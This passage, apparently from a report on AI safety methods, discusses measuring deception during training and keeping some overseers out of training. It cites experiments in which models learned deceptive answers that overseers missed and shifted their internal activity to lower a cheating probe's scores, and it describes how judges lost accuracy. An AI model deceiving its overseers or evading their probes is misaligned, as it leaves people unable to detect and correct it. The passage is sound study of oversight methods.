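They should repeat these measurements throughout training. In Li and colleagues' experiments, deception under a fixed overseer first fell and then rose sharply, because training reinforced deceptive answers that the overseer missed. A single early measurement could have caught only the low point and missed the rise. A low rate of bad behaviour also doesn't prove that the detector still works. In one of Wong and colleagues' experiments, a probe trained on examples of the model's own cheating kept cheating low in new training runs, but the model's internal activity still shifted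 in ways that lowered the probe's scores.

Developers should also keep one overseer out of training. The blog post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives a numerical argument for this. Suppose one in ten training methods produces an aligned model, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If developers use the test only on finished models, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned models out of 100 pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If they train every model to pass, and misaligned models can easily learn to do so, a model that passes still has only a 10% chance of being aligned.

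The advantage is much smaller if aligned models are rare and the test is weak. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely as the others to pass, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. A reserved test can also become less informative if developers repeatedly use its results to choose the next training method, because each choice favours models that pass it. A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that some measures of alignment are more useful for training and others as reserved tests, and that what developers leave out of training determines how well they can measure alignment afterwards.

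An overseer kept out of training can also lose accuracy. In three of Wong and colleagues' training runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. All four judges had the same instructions, so they may have shared the same weaknesses. A better reserved overseer would work differently from the one used in training, for example by checking the log against fixed rules.

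Reserved planted cases become useful when developers update the overseer as well as the model, as Li and colleagues did. An overseer that learns to catch the model's latest lies may get worse at catching older kinds. Planted cases would reveal this, but the model's new answers might not, because the model may no longer tell those older kinds of lies.
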